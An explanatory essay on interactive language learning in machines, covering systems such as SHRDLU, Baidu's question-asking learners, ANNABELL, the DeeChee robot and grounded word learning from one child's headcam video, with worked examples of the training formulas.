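# How machines learn language through interaction, without built-in linguistic parts

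## What does it mean to acquire language through interaction, without built-in linguistic parts?

For decades, programmers who wanted a machine to handle human language wrote the grammar, dictionary and rules for replying themselves. Today they mostly build a general learning system that learns the language from examples. Interactive language learning is the branch of this work in which the learner speaks or acts, and what it receives next depends on what it did. Some researchers want better conversational machines. Others want to understand children, and use artificial learners for experiments that would be unethical with a child, such as raising one learner with a partner who says "what?" and another with a partner who never does.

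SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, is the classic example of a hand-written language system. A person types English, and the program moves blocks on a simulated table and answers questions about them. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes its parts: a parser (a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together) with a large grammar of English, routines that turn the parsed sentence into a meaning, a system for planning and deduction, and a simpler set of programs for composing replies. Winograd also wrote the dictionary by hand. Its entry for "cube" tests whether an object is a block with equal sides. If the user asks whether the table can pick up blocks, the program answers no, because "pick up" requires an animate subject and the dictionary marks "table" as inanimate. If the user asks about a "steeple", the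 program stops at the unknown word. The user can then define a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program will build one. SHRDLU could learn this word from conversation only because it already had the grammar needed to read the definition.

Commercial systems were cruder and lasted longer. In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a design from 1977 that dominated industry for over 30 years. It uses a form with slots to fill (departure city, date, time) and a question for each slot. The simplest versions recognise a request for an alarm through a hand-written list of phrasings, such as "wake me up" and "set the alarm", so they miss requests phrased in other ways, such as "I need to be awake by six".

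The learner in *Listen, Interact and Talk* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2017), built at the Chinese company Baidu, is a single neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The input is a picture with an object on each of four sides and a sentence from a teacher, such as "what is on the south". The network outputs some words, which are meaningless at first. The teacher then gives it a sentence, such as "yes on the east is cherry", and a score of +1 if the reply was right or −1 if it was not. Nobody tells the network what "cherry" means or that "on" is a preposition. Its weights shift a little after each exchange.

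### Three claims in one phrase

A linguistic module is a part that someone builds by hand for language alone. Saying that a system has no such modules can mean three different things, and people switch between them without saying so.

The weakest claim is that nobody wrote linguistic knowledge into the learner. This is plainly false of SHRDLU and true of the Baidu network, although the experimenters put knowledge of English into the sentence patterns they wrote for the network's scripted teacher. The network also receives its sentences already cut into words, which no infant does. Linguistic knowledge can also enter through the data. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that one track let entrants use a parser trained on the Penn Treebank, a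 collection of sentences with grammatical analyses by experts. Such a parser contains no hand-written rules, but every example it learned from was analysed according to somebody's theory of grammar.

A stronger claim is that no part of the architecture is reserved for language. This is doubtful for the Baidu network, which has one level that runs over the words in a sentence and another that runs over the sentences in a conversation. That layout suits dialogue but would be an odd choice for most other tasks. The claim is more plausible for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, since engineers use much the same design for images and sound. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, accept that large models seem to have no language-specific bias restricting which grammars they can learn.

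Every learner starts with some bias, in the technical sense of a preference among the possibilities that fit its data. Any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, as Bazin and colleagues point out about the speech a child hears, so the data alone cannot pick out a grammar. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, the teacher never asks during training about an avocado to the east, though avocados appear elsewhere and other things appear in the east. When an avocado finally appears there, the training record is consistent with answering "avocado", staying silent, or using a special word for eastern avocados. The network answers 98.3% of such questions correctly, helped by an image-processing part that applies the same detectors all over the picture, so an avocado produces much the same response wherever it lies. A lookup table would have no answer, but it too has a bias,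 towards treating every case as unrelated to every other. The remaining question is whether a learner needs biases about language in particular, which is central to the argument over innate grammar.

### What the learner receives

Exposure is learning from language that others produce and that the learner's own utterances do not affect. Signals differ in how much they depend on the learner and how much information they give it.

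| Signal | What arrives | Example with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Other people's talk | A girl hears her parents discuss who will collect her from nursery |
| Demonstration | A model of what to say in her situation | Her father holds up a cup and says "cup" |
| Correction | A better version of what she said | She says "he goed home" and her mother replies "yes, he went home" |
| Reward | A sign of approval or disapproval | She says "more milk" and her grandfather beams |
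| Success at a shared task | The outcome itself | She asks for the red ball and her brother rolls her the red one |

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) compares signals of this sort in ten versions of one exercise. The learner reads that Mary travelled to the kitchen, and the teacher asks where Mary is. After a wrong answer, the teacher may say only that it is incorrect, hint that Mary is downstairs, or give the answer. If the house has six rooms, three of them downstairs, a bare "no" leaves five candidates, the hint leaves at most three, and the correction leaves one. But a complete beginner can't tell from the text alone that "yes" is better than "no". Most versions therefore add a reward outside the dialogue, which signals approval as a nod would.

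Real caregivers seldom correct grammar outright. Instead, they give communicative feedback, which signals whether they understood the child ("yeah" or "huh?"), and they reuse the child's sentence pattern, answering "I eat" with "Mommy eats too" (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*). These cues are plentiful but noisy. For example, a "what?" can follow a grammatical sentence in which the child mispronounced a word.

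Authors draw the line between feedback and demonstration differently. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) describes its set-up as corrective feedback. A student model continues a sentence from its first five tokens (words or pieces of words), and a teacher model writes its own continuation from the same five tokens. But the teacher model never receives the student's attempt, so its continuation is a demonstration.

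Some researchers treat success at a task as the thing to be learned. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (2016), for example, equates understanding a language with being able to cooperate with its other users in real environments. Such tasks usually require grounding, which means connecting words to things perceived or done and not only to other words. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, describes grounding in terms of percepts, actions and situations. A system can be grounded and still have built-in linguistic parts. SHRDLU, for instance, connected "cube" to objects in its simulated world through a definition that Winograd typed in. A network trained only on transcripts has no hand-written dictionary, but its words aren't connected to any objects.

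### Learning by prediction

Most current systems begin with exposure, in the form of next-word prediction. A language model is a network that takes the words so far and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that after "the dog chased the" a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, and the text does continue with "cat". The penalty for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the penalty. Once the probability has risen to 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. Ma and colleagues write the total for a sentence of tokens t₁ to tₗ as

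L = −Σ log P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

with the sum running over every position but the last. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. Grammar comes in because it helps with the guessing: a model that has picked up number agreement will expect "are" after "the dogs". And the text stays the same however badly the model guesses, which is what makes this exposure and not interaction.

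Researchers also use these probabilities to test a model's grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, such as "the dogs are asleep" and "the dogs is asleep". The model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues report two objections to this test. The first is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so the test holds models to a lower standard. The second is that a sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning.

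### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning does without a text to copy. The learner produces an utterance, a partner or a scoring program returns a reward, and training makes that utterance more or less likely in future. Ma and colleagues spell out how this fits language: the words so far are the situation, the choice of the next token is the action, and the reward comes when the sentence is finished. The basic update is

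change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(utterance)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that utterance more probable. The baseline is the reward the learner could expect anyway, often an average. Without it, a teacher who gives +1 for poor answers and +2 for good ones would reinforce both.

When rewards are measured against their average, an unexpected success changes a learner far more than an expected failure. For example, suppose a learner has only two possible replies to "what is on the east". It outputs "apple", which is right, with probability 0.2 and "cherry" with probability 0.8. Rewards are +1 and −1, so the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The learner keeps one adjustable score per reply and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. If it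 outputs "apple", reward minus baseline is 1.6. The gradient for the chosen reply's score is one minus its probability, here 0.8, and for the other score it is −0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the score for "apple" rises by 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the score for "cherry" falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of "apple" from 0.20 to 0.47. If the learner outputs "cherry" instead, reward minus baseline is −0.4 and the gradient for the chosen score is 0.2, so each score moves by 0.04 and the probability of "apple" rises only to 0.21.

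In this formula, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so one reward multiplies the whole sum. If "Daddy goed work" gets a puzzled look, the update penalizes "Daddy" as well as "goed". Liu and colleagues call this problem credit assignment and treat it as the central challenge for learning from caregivers' reactions.

The other difficulty is getting started, because with a vocabulary of 50 words, random output will match a given five-word answer only about once in 312 million tries. In a test by Zhang and colleagues that mixed familiar questions with new combinations, a network that learned from reward alone scored 0%, one that only imitated the teacher scored 83.7%, and one that did both scored 98.9%. Most of that last score comes from something close to exposure, since after a question the teacher states the expected answer whatever the learner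 said, and only an occasional "yes" or "no" depends on the learner's reply. Reward, together with the extra control network that applies it, accounts for the last 15 points.

This is why researchers now tend to put exposure first or interleave it with reward. Liu and colleagues train a small model to predict child-directed speech (what adults say to young children), measure its grammar, and only then apply rewards, so that any later change is due to the rewards. Both Liu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues use proximal policy optimization for the reward stage, a refinement of the basic update that limits how much a single step can change the model.

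### How much language it takes

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to the estimate Warstadt and colleagues use. Over twelve years that adds up to 24 to 84 million, which the organisers of BabyLM rounded up to 100 million for their larger track. The estimate includes overheard speech as well as speech addressed to the child, and the amount addressed to the child can differ tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. Large language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a child hears. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, trained on trillions of words. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need more than 140,000 years to hear one trillion.

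The comparison is rough, partly because developers usually count tokens rather than words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) warns that the two counts are not interchangeable, because one word can yield several tokens. Models can also reread their text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) confirms that BabyLM still sets its English limits at 10 and 100 million words, but a model may read its corpus up to ten times. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once. A model that reads 100 million words ten times encounters a billion words, so even a "child-sized" model can get more practice than a child.

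None of this changes the gap's order of magnitude, which remains unexplained. Interaction is only one possible explanation. Children have it and pretraining does not, but children also see and handle what people are talking about, and they may be born with a head start. Better engineering also closes some of the gap. The best entries in the first BabyLM Challenge outscored Llama 2 on the challenge's own tests.

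### Three views of what has to be learned

Nativists hold that children can learn language mainly because of what they are born with. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the language children hear is too limited to determine a grammar, yet they all arrive at the same complex rules. He concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. One premise of the argument is that children learn only from positive evidence, meaning examples of what people do say, and get no reliable information about what is ungrammatical. If feedback such as a caregiver's "huh?" gives children usable information about their errors, that premise is weaker, though the conclusion might still hold on other grounds.

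On the usage-based view, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello did much to develop, grammar grows out of particular phrases used in particular situations. A child who gets what she wants by saying "more milk" and "more juice" learns a pattern, "more" plus a thing wanted, and over the years such patterns become more abstract and connect with one another. This takes abilities that are also used for much besides language, such as spotting regularities and working out what another person intends. Conversation is central because it is where a child finds out what people are trying to do with their words.

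The text-prediction view, which took shape around the success of large language models, is that predicting enough text is sufficient for learning grammar, and perhaps a good deal of meaning, without a partner, a body or innate rules. The fluency of current models is strong evidence that a machine can learn language this way. It is weaker evidence about children, who learn from far less language. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic amounts of child-like language generally do worse than people on tests of syntax, and that making the text more child-like gives mixed results.

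## Can a system learn to converse from nothing but talk with a teacher?

Learning by text prediction takes a great deal of text that other people wrote. A few researchers have instead built systems that start with no text and get every sentence from a teacher. One is ANNABELL, a neural network from the universities of Sassari and Plymouth. In *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language*, Golosio, Cangelosi and colleagues (2015) typed short sentences to it as if to a four-year-old girl with a sister, two cousins and a friend called Letizia, then taught it to answer questions about them. They built it to model how a child's mind handles sentences, not as a commercial product. Current language models converse far better, so ANNABELL is now mainly of historical interest, but it is simple enough for a reader to follow a single answer from the first lesson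 to the test.

The network has 2.1 million artificial neurons, and its structure follows a psychological theory of working memory, the memory that holds a telephone number while you dial it. One short-term store holds the current sentence, up to ten words. The "focus of attention" holds a group of up to four words, and a goal stack holds tasks that have to wait. A long-term memory keeps the sentences the teacher has typed. A central executive chooses among mental actions, small operations on words: moving to the next word, copying the current word into the focus of attention, and fetching a sentence that contains the copied words.

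### Teaching one answer

Suppose the teacher wants a reply to "tell me a mammal". ANNABELL has five modes of operation, and the lesson uses all of them.

In acquisition mode, the network reads "the dog is a mammal" one word at a time. In association mode, it stores the sentence and links it to every run of up to four neighbouring words. This five-word sentence contains 14 such runs (five single words, four pairs, three triples and two runs of four), and any of them can later retrieve the whole sentence.

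The teacher then types "tell me a mammal" and starts the exploration mode, in which the network chooses actions partly at random. It skips some words, copies others, and uses what it has copied to fetch a sentence. In the lesson that Golosio and colleagues describe in the preprint's appendices, the teacher types a target for each stage. The first target is "mammal", which the network reaches when it happens to skip three words and copy the fourth. The second is the sentence "the dog is a mammal", which the network eventually fetches using "mammal" as the cue. The last is "dog", which it reaches by skipping one word and copying the next.

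These intermediate targets shorten the search. The question has 10 possible runs of words and the right sentence has 14. If every run is equally likely to come up and 13 stored sentences contain "mammal", a random search would reach "dog" by this route roughly once in 10 × 13 × 14 = 1,820 attempts. With a target at each stage, the search needs on average 10, 13 and 14 attempts, or about 37 in all.

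In reward mode the network replays the successful route. At each step it strengthens the connection between the state it was in (which words were in which store) and the action it took there. The reward does not reinforce the word "dog" itself. If it did, the network would probably answer "dog" to any similar question, including "tell me a reptile".

ANNABELL has learned a procedure, which it applies in exploitation mode. When the teacher types "tell me a reptile", the network repeatedly takes the action it has stored with the state most similar to its current one. It skips three words and copies "reptile", retrieves "the turtle is a reptile", then skips one word and outputs "turtle". After a single lesson about one animal, ANNABELL could answer the same question for all six categories in its data.

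### Why the lesson transfers

Golosio and colleagues prove in the preprint that the choice of actions is equivalent to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard method that stores its training examples and lets the few most similar ones vote on each new case. The distance between two states S and S′ is

d(S, S′) = Σₘ Wₘ Σⱼ (sₘⱼ − s′ₘⱼ)²

where sₘⱼ is 1 if neuron j in store m is active and 0 if it is not, and Wₘ is the weight of that store. Each position in a sentence has exactly one active neuron, the one for the word that stands there. Changing a word switches one neuron off and another on, which adds 2 to the distance if the store has weight 1. In the store that holds the question, then, "tell me a reptile" lies at distance 2 from "tell me a mammal". An unrelated command such as "bring a book to Alfred" differs in all five positions (an empty position counts as a word of its own) and lies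 at distance 10.

By the same arithmetic, "Please tell me a mammal" also lies at distance 10, because the extra word moves all the others by one place. Golosio and colleagues acknowledge that the system is very sensitive to word position, but say that scanning a sentence word by word makes up for some of this.

Harder questions need one more part, the comparison structure, which registers when a word in one store is the same as a word in another. Suppose ANNABELL has learned to add two to a number by fetching "six plus two equals eight", and the teacher then asks it to add three to seven. Its memory holds both "seven plus two equals nine" and "seven plus three equals ten". By words alone, the sentence with "two" is closer to the training example (distance 4 against 6), but it gives the wrong answer. In training, the number after "plus" matched the number in the task. The sentence with "two"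 lacks that match, and because the comparison structure has a weight of 5, the mismatch adds 10 to its distance. The distances become 14 and 6, so ANNABELL fetches the right sentence.

ANNABELL's most impressive answers require many such steps in sequence. Asked "is your friend younger than you", it answers "no, she is older". To do this, it has to fetch the sentence that names Letizia as the friend, fetch her age (five) and its own (four), compare the two numbers, and replace the name with a pronoun. The teacher had taught it to count and led it through similar questions about other people. No part of the network is dedicated to counting, comparing numbers or choosing pronouns.

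### What the tests measured

In the experiment, ANNABELL received 1,587 input sentences and produced 521 sentences in reply. Only 887 of the inputs were for learning (745 statements and 142 training questions), and 700 were test questions. At an average of 5.6 words a sentence, the learning material comes to about 5,000 words, roughly what a child hears in a day by the lowest estimates.

For three of the five datasets, Golosio and colleagues sorted the questions into groups of at least four with a similar structure. They trained the system on one or more questions from each group, tested it on the rest, and repeated this four times with different training questions. They counted an answer as correct only if both its grammar and content were right. In a further test, they replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with random strings of letters.

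| Dataset | Example of a question | Correct, real words | Correct, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "is Dad older than Mum" | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Parts of the body | "what can you do with your legs" | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Categories | "tell me a big reptile" | 95.3% | 76.7% |

The random strings are the more revealing test because they show that ANNABELL can generalise, applying a procedure to words that were not in its training. They also show that the meanings of words matter little to it, since it answers questions about a meaningless string as well as it answers questions about Mum. It is finding and rearranging sentences, and Golosio and colleagues accept that its language has no grounding.

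A fourth dataset was a text-only house of 25 rooms. The teacher asks for an object from a room two moves away ("bring a book to Alfred"), and ANNABELL has to issue the commands to walk there, take the object, walk back and hand it over. It completed 83% of these errands after one training example and 100% after five. The early figures are unstable because each of the four rounds had only 28 errands. After one example, ANNABELL completed 18 in one round and 27 in another.

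New sentence patterns were harder than new words. Golosio and colleagues took 462 grammatical patterns from earlier work by Hinaut and Dominey, trained the system on nine tenths of them, and asked it who did what to whom in the rest. It got 9.2% of the roles wrong, and 36.7% of the sentences contained at least one mistake. Hinaut and Dominey's model, which they had designed for this task, got the same share of roles wrong, but only 24.4% of the sentences contained a mistake.

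The last dataset comes closest to conversation. It follows a recording from the CHILDES archive in which a boy who is almost six talks with his mother about video games and a school costume. The experimenters made up past events to fit the boy's remarks and typed them into ANNABELL as statements. They then rehearsed a parallel conversation with it, about games in a park and toys in a box, before testing it on the original topics. When his mother asked how many games he had played, the boy said he didn't know, whereas ANNABELL named three and counted them. Golosio and colleagues report that ANNABELL's ratio of different words to total words, 0.68, was close to the boy's 0.64. This is weak evidence of similar ability, because the teacher had supplied both the facts and the pattern of the replies.

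### How blank was the slate?

Golosio and colleagues describe ANNABELL as starting from a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, with no prior knowledge of sentence structure, word meanings or word classes. This is fair in that nobody gave it a grammar or a dictionary, but it started with a good deal else built in.

The mental actions are fixed from the start. ANNABELL learns when to copy a word or fetch a sentence, but it doesn't have to discover that sentences consist of words, or that part of a sentence is useful for finding the rest. The comparison structure is also built in. Without it, the average score on the three datasets falls from 86.5% to 76.0%, and without the goal stack it falls to 66.5%. The experimenters set the comparison structure's weight to 5 because that gave the best score on these same datasets, which probably inflates the results a little.

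The way the teacher types also helps the system. The teacher separates the words, puts a question mark at the start of each question, and splits off endings, so that "animals" becomes "animal -s" and "writing" becomes "write -ing". A child has to work out for herself that "animals" has two parts. The data also include at least 53 "how-to" sentences that state rules in plain English, such as "the possessive pronoun for a female person is her". Nobody built these rules into the network, and it still had to learn how to use them, but few four-year-olds get grammar lessons like these.

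ANNABELL's machinery may not be strictly for language. In the preprint, Golosio and colleagues argue that a "word" could be any input pattern and that the same structure would suit many other kinds of behaviour, though they demonstrate it only on text. ANNABELL's memory began empty, but the operations it needed for handling sentences were built in.

The training is also less interactive than it looks. In the lesson about mammals, the teacher types the target before the search begins and does not react to the failed attempts, which stay inside the network. Most of the information therefore comes from a demonstration of the right answer, and the network uses trial and error only to find a way of reaching it.

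### Starting from sounds

ANNABELL receives words already separated, but DeeChee, the child-sized humanoid robot in *Interactive Language Learning by Robots* (Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders, 2012), had to find them in running speech. Its task corresponds to the stage at which infants of about 6 to 14 months move from babbling to their first word forms. The experimenters asked 34 people from outside the project to teach it the names of shapes and colours in their own words, in two four-minute sessions.

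DeeChee begins by babbling random syllables. A speech recogniser turns the teacher's talk into a stream of basic speech sounds with no gaps between words, and the program counts every possible syllable in it. "Red box", for example, yields "red" and "box", but also "re", "ed" and "bo". DeeChee then produces more often the syllables it has heard more often. If it has heard three syllables of some type once, three times and six times respectively, it produces them with probabilities of 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. When the teacher says something like "well done", the program picks one syllable from DeeChee's last utterance, favouring those that the teacher has used often and recently, and stores it in a lexicon. DeeChee produces stored syllables more often from then on.

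Lyon and colleagues argue that variable pronunciation keeps the most frequent words in speech, such as "a" and "and", from dominating the counts. They cite a study of telephone calls in which "and" was pronounced 80 different ways within four hours of speech. This spreads its count over many syllables, while words that carry information, such as "red", are pronounced more consistently. One teacher said "a" 53 times and "red" 51 times, and among the syllables that begin and end with a consonant, DeeChee heard "red" most often.

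Over all the sessions, DeeChee uttered 79 of the words its teachers were trying to teach, counting each word once per teacher. It stored only 25 of them, mostly because the teachers didn't notice the others in the babble. It also stored 55 syllables that were not words and 22 words that nobody was trying to teach, such as "this". Some teachers praised whatever it said. One teacher stopped teaching shapes and colours and gave a history lesson on the fall of Constantinople instead, and DeeChee produced only one proper word.

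Most of what worked here came from listening. The system counted the teacher's syllables, which brought the right words into its babble. Praise, the interactive part, locked in mistakes more often than words. The experimenters varied their instructions to the teachers and, in one round, filtered the syllables, but they never ran a round without the praise mechanism, so its net effect is unknown. The interaction may have helped in a way that the counts don't measure, since people who believe they are talking to a small child tend to repeat themselves and use short sentences.

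DeeChee also had a head start, since it came with the speech sounds of English, the rules for which consonants can stand together in a syllable, a fixed rhythm of turn-taking and a list of phrases that counted as praise. It learned only sounds, and nothing in the program connected the word "red" to red things.

### Learning from what the teacher says back

Approval conveys little information, and in ordinary conversation the other person's reply usually contains much more. Weston's exercise with Mary in the kitchen compares ten kinds of teacher response. He also tested whether a network could learn from the replies alone. His method, forward prediction, trains the network to predict what the teacher will say after a given answer.

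The network reads the story and the question and gives each candidate answer a probability. It then receives a marker showing which answer the student in the training record gave, and the marker passes to later layers at a strength equal to the network's probability for that answer. If the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02, the marker has a strength of 0.9 when the student said "kitchen" and 0.02 when the student said "bedroom". The later layers can learn that "yes, that's right" tends to follow a strong marker and "no, that's incorrect" a weak one. The network can predict replies this way only if its probabilities are good, so training it to predict them pushes it towards the right answers, even though it gets no signal that "yes" is better than "no". After training, the experimenter removes the later layers and reads off the answer probabilities.

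When the teacher corrected mistakes verbally but gave no reward, forward prediction reached 99% accuracy on the short stories, even though the students in the recorded conversations had been right only 1% of the time. A network that copied only rewarded answers had nothing to copy and stayed at 29%. On about 10,000 test questions about films, forward prediction scored 58% and the copying network 21%.

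Forward prediction depends on replies that contain some information. When the teacher said only "yes" or "no" and the students were almost always wrong, nearly every reply was a "no", and forward prediction scored only 30%. That version also included rewards, and copying the few rewarded answers gave 91%, while combining the two methods gave 96%. Forward prediction also did badly, at 15% to 23%, when the student had to ask "can you help me?" before the teacher gave the correct answer, because the useful reply came too long after the question. Combining it with reward raised this to between 84% and 95%.

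Strictly speaking, Weston's network did not interact. The answers in the record came from a fixed procedure with a set error rate, so nothing the network did changed what it received next. It learned through exposure to recorded conversations, though these were full of feedback. A follow-up, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), let the learner give its own answers inside a simulator. There it could learn from numerical rewards and, under certain conditions, from the teacher's words.

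### Learning to ask

A script made Weston's students ask for help, but the learner in *Interactive Language Acquisition with One-shot Visual Concept Learning through a Conversational Game* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2018) has to find out when to ask. The paper comes from the Baidu team that had earlier taught a network to name objects to the north, south, east and west. The learner sees a picture while a scripted teacher asks what it is, names it or says nothing. If the learner asks a question such as "what is it", the teacher names the object and gives a reward of 0.1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer about an object and −1 for a wrong answer or an unhelpful silence. A learner that asks about a new object and then names it correctly next time gets a total of 1.1, while one that guesses at new objects will nearly always get −1.

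The network learns from these rewards and, at the same time, by predicting the teacher's sentences. It also has a memory with ten slots, where it can store a description of a picture together with the word that the teacher used for it. To produce each word of a reply, it mixes two sets of probabilities:

p(word) = (1 − g) × p(word from the language network) + g × p(word from memory)

The network computes the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, for each word. The gate is low for "i can see", where the words come from sentence patterns the network learned over thousands of games, and high for the name of the object. Suppose g is 0.9, the memory gives "cherry" a probability of 0.95, and the language network, which was trained only on animals, gives it 0.001. The mixture is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so the learner says "i can see cherry" after hearing "cherry" once.

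Zhang and colleagues trained the network on animals, then froze its weights and tested it on fruit. A session counted as a success only if the learner asked about every new fruit and correctly named it when it came up again. With one-word exchanges, the full system succeeded in 97.4% of sessions. The same network scored 0% when trained by reward alone and 28.6% when trained by imitation alone. The team's method from the year before, which also combined imitation with reward, scored 32.1%. With whole sentences and varied pictures, the full system scored 82.8%.

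Here, reward taught the learner to fit its reply to what was in its memory, something that listening can't teach. The imitating network had the same memory and heard the same kind of teacher, but it tended to speak as the teacher speaks, whether or not it had met the object before. The designers rewarded the learner for asking, so the habit of asking isn't surprising. More interestingly, the habit carried over from animals to fruit, which the learner had never seen.

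This "one-shot" learning is narrower than a child's. The network chooses its words from a fixed list of 80, which must include "cherry" before the first lesson, so the learner acquires only the link between that word and a picture. The network stores new links only in the ten-slot memory, overwriting the least recently used slot. The teacher states facts in eight ways, all variations on "this is cherry". Zhang and colleagues concede that extending the method to real language might not be simple.

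### What took their place

All these learners worked in small worlds that people had prepared for them. ANNABELL needed a guided lesson for each new kind of question, and DeeChee learned, on average, less than one of its target words from eight minutes of a person's full attention. A method that takes so much teaching per word can't cover a language of tens of thousands of words and endless topics, but learning from text could, because people had already written it.

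Developers of conversational systems therefore turned to large language models, which learn first from text and then from people's reactions. As in Zhang and colleagues' game, imitation supplies the sentences and reward shapes their use, now on a vastly larger scale. The teacher's role is smaller, however, because the model is already fluent when people rate its answers, and their ratings influence how it uses the language it has.

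Researchers who study children and robots still use small learners, either to explain how language develops or to let a machine pick up new instructions on the spot. Giorgi, Cangelosi and Masala (2021), in *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture*, put ANNABELL's architecture into a humanoid robot, so that a tutor could explain a new command in terms of actions the robot had already learned.

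## How do words become connected to objects and actions?

ANNABELL could answer that a dog is a mammal without being able to find a dog in a photograph. Linking words to the world is a separate problem. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined someone saying "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in a field. The word could mean the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* lists further difficulties for infants: they hear words in a continuous stream, people mention things that are absent, and many words don't refer to objects.

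A learner can narrow down a word's meaning through exposure, by watching many scenes in which people use the word. It can also learn through interaction, by doing something and hearing what people call it.

### Comparing scenes

Suppose a girl can tell a ball, a shoe and a cup apart but doesn't yet know the word "ball". She sees and hears the following.

| Scene | What her father says | What she can see |
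|---|---|---|
| 1 | "look, a ball" | ball, shoe |
| 2 | "throw the ball" | ball, cup |
| 3 | "where's the ball?" | shoe, cup |
| 4 | "put your shoe on" | shoe, cup |

After the first scene, "ball" could mean the ball or the shoe. The second suggests it means the ball, the only object in view both times. In the third, the ball has rolled under the sofa. A learner that ruled out every object missing from a scene would now have no candidates left. One that counted how often each object was in view when the word was used would have a three-way tie, with two for each object. The fourth scene breaks the tie because the shoe and the cup are in view but nobody says "ball". The girl has now heard the word both times she saw the ball, but only two of the three times she saw each of the other objects.

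Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that both adults and children can do it in the laboratory. Researchers disagree about how well it works in a real home, and about whether people keep track of several possible meanings at once or hold a single guess until it fails.

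Earlier computer models of this process took lists much like this table as input. Critics objected that such a list already contains much of the answer, because whoever made it has decided that the shoe is one object, that its laces aren't separate objects, and that the carpet can be left out.

### From lists to video

The network in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns without the lists, from video frames and the words spoken at about the same moment. One part of it turns a frame into a vector of 512 numbers. Another part has a vector for each word and averages the vectors of the words in an utterance. Averaging discards word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get the same vector.

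Training makes the vector of an utterance similar to the vector of the frame that went with it, and dissimilar to the vectors of other frames. Vong and Lake (2025) set out this contrastive objective in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. For a batch of N pairs, with uᵢ as the vector of utterance i and vᵢ as the vector of its frame, the penalty is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

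where uᵢ·vⱼ measures the similarity of two vectors and τ is a small constant, 0.07 in their experiments. The fraction is the probability that the network would give to the right frame if it had to choose one from the batch. A second penalty does the same in the other direction, choosing an utterance for each frame, and training uses the average of the two.

In a batch of three, the utterance "look, a ball" might have a similarity of 0.5 to its own frame and of 0.4 and 0.3 to the others. Dividing the similarities by τ = 0.07 enlarges the differences between them, so the right frame gets a probability of 0.77 and a penalty of 0.26. If τ were 1, the probability would be only 0.37. If all three similarities were equal, the probability would be a third and the penalty 1.10.

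The denominator plays the same role as the fourth scene in the table. Seeing shoes and cups in frames where "ball" is not spoken weakens the word's association with those objects. The method needs no list of objects and no rule about what words may mean. Like text prediction, it learns only from exposure.

### One child's recordings

The videos come from SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The footage covers about 1% of the child's waking hours. The part of the network that handles images had been trained beforehand on only this child's video.

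The researchers tested the network the way psychologists test infants. It received a word and four pictures and picked the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's, so guessing would score 25%. One test used frames from the child's own videos and 22 common words such as "car", "crib" and "stairs". The other used 64 words and photographs the network had never seen, each showing a single object on a white background.

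| Version | The child's own frames | New objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| The network as designed | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Image part left untrained | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on web pictures | 66.7% | 99.4% |

A version of the network trained on the same pictures and sentences, but with their pairings shuffled, learned almost nothing. The network must therefore learn from how words are paired with frames.

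The comparison with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, makes the small network look better than it is. The two score nearly the same on the child's own frames, but those frames are hard for any system to judge, and CLIP also does poorly there on vague categories such as "floor" and "hand". On clean photographs, CLIP is close to perfect, while the small network gets more than half its answers right for only 16 of the 64 words. Some of those words were rare in the recordings, with "kayak" and "pizza" occurring three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball".

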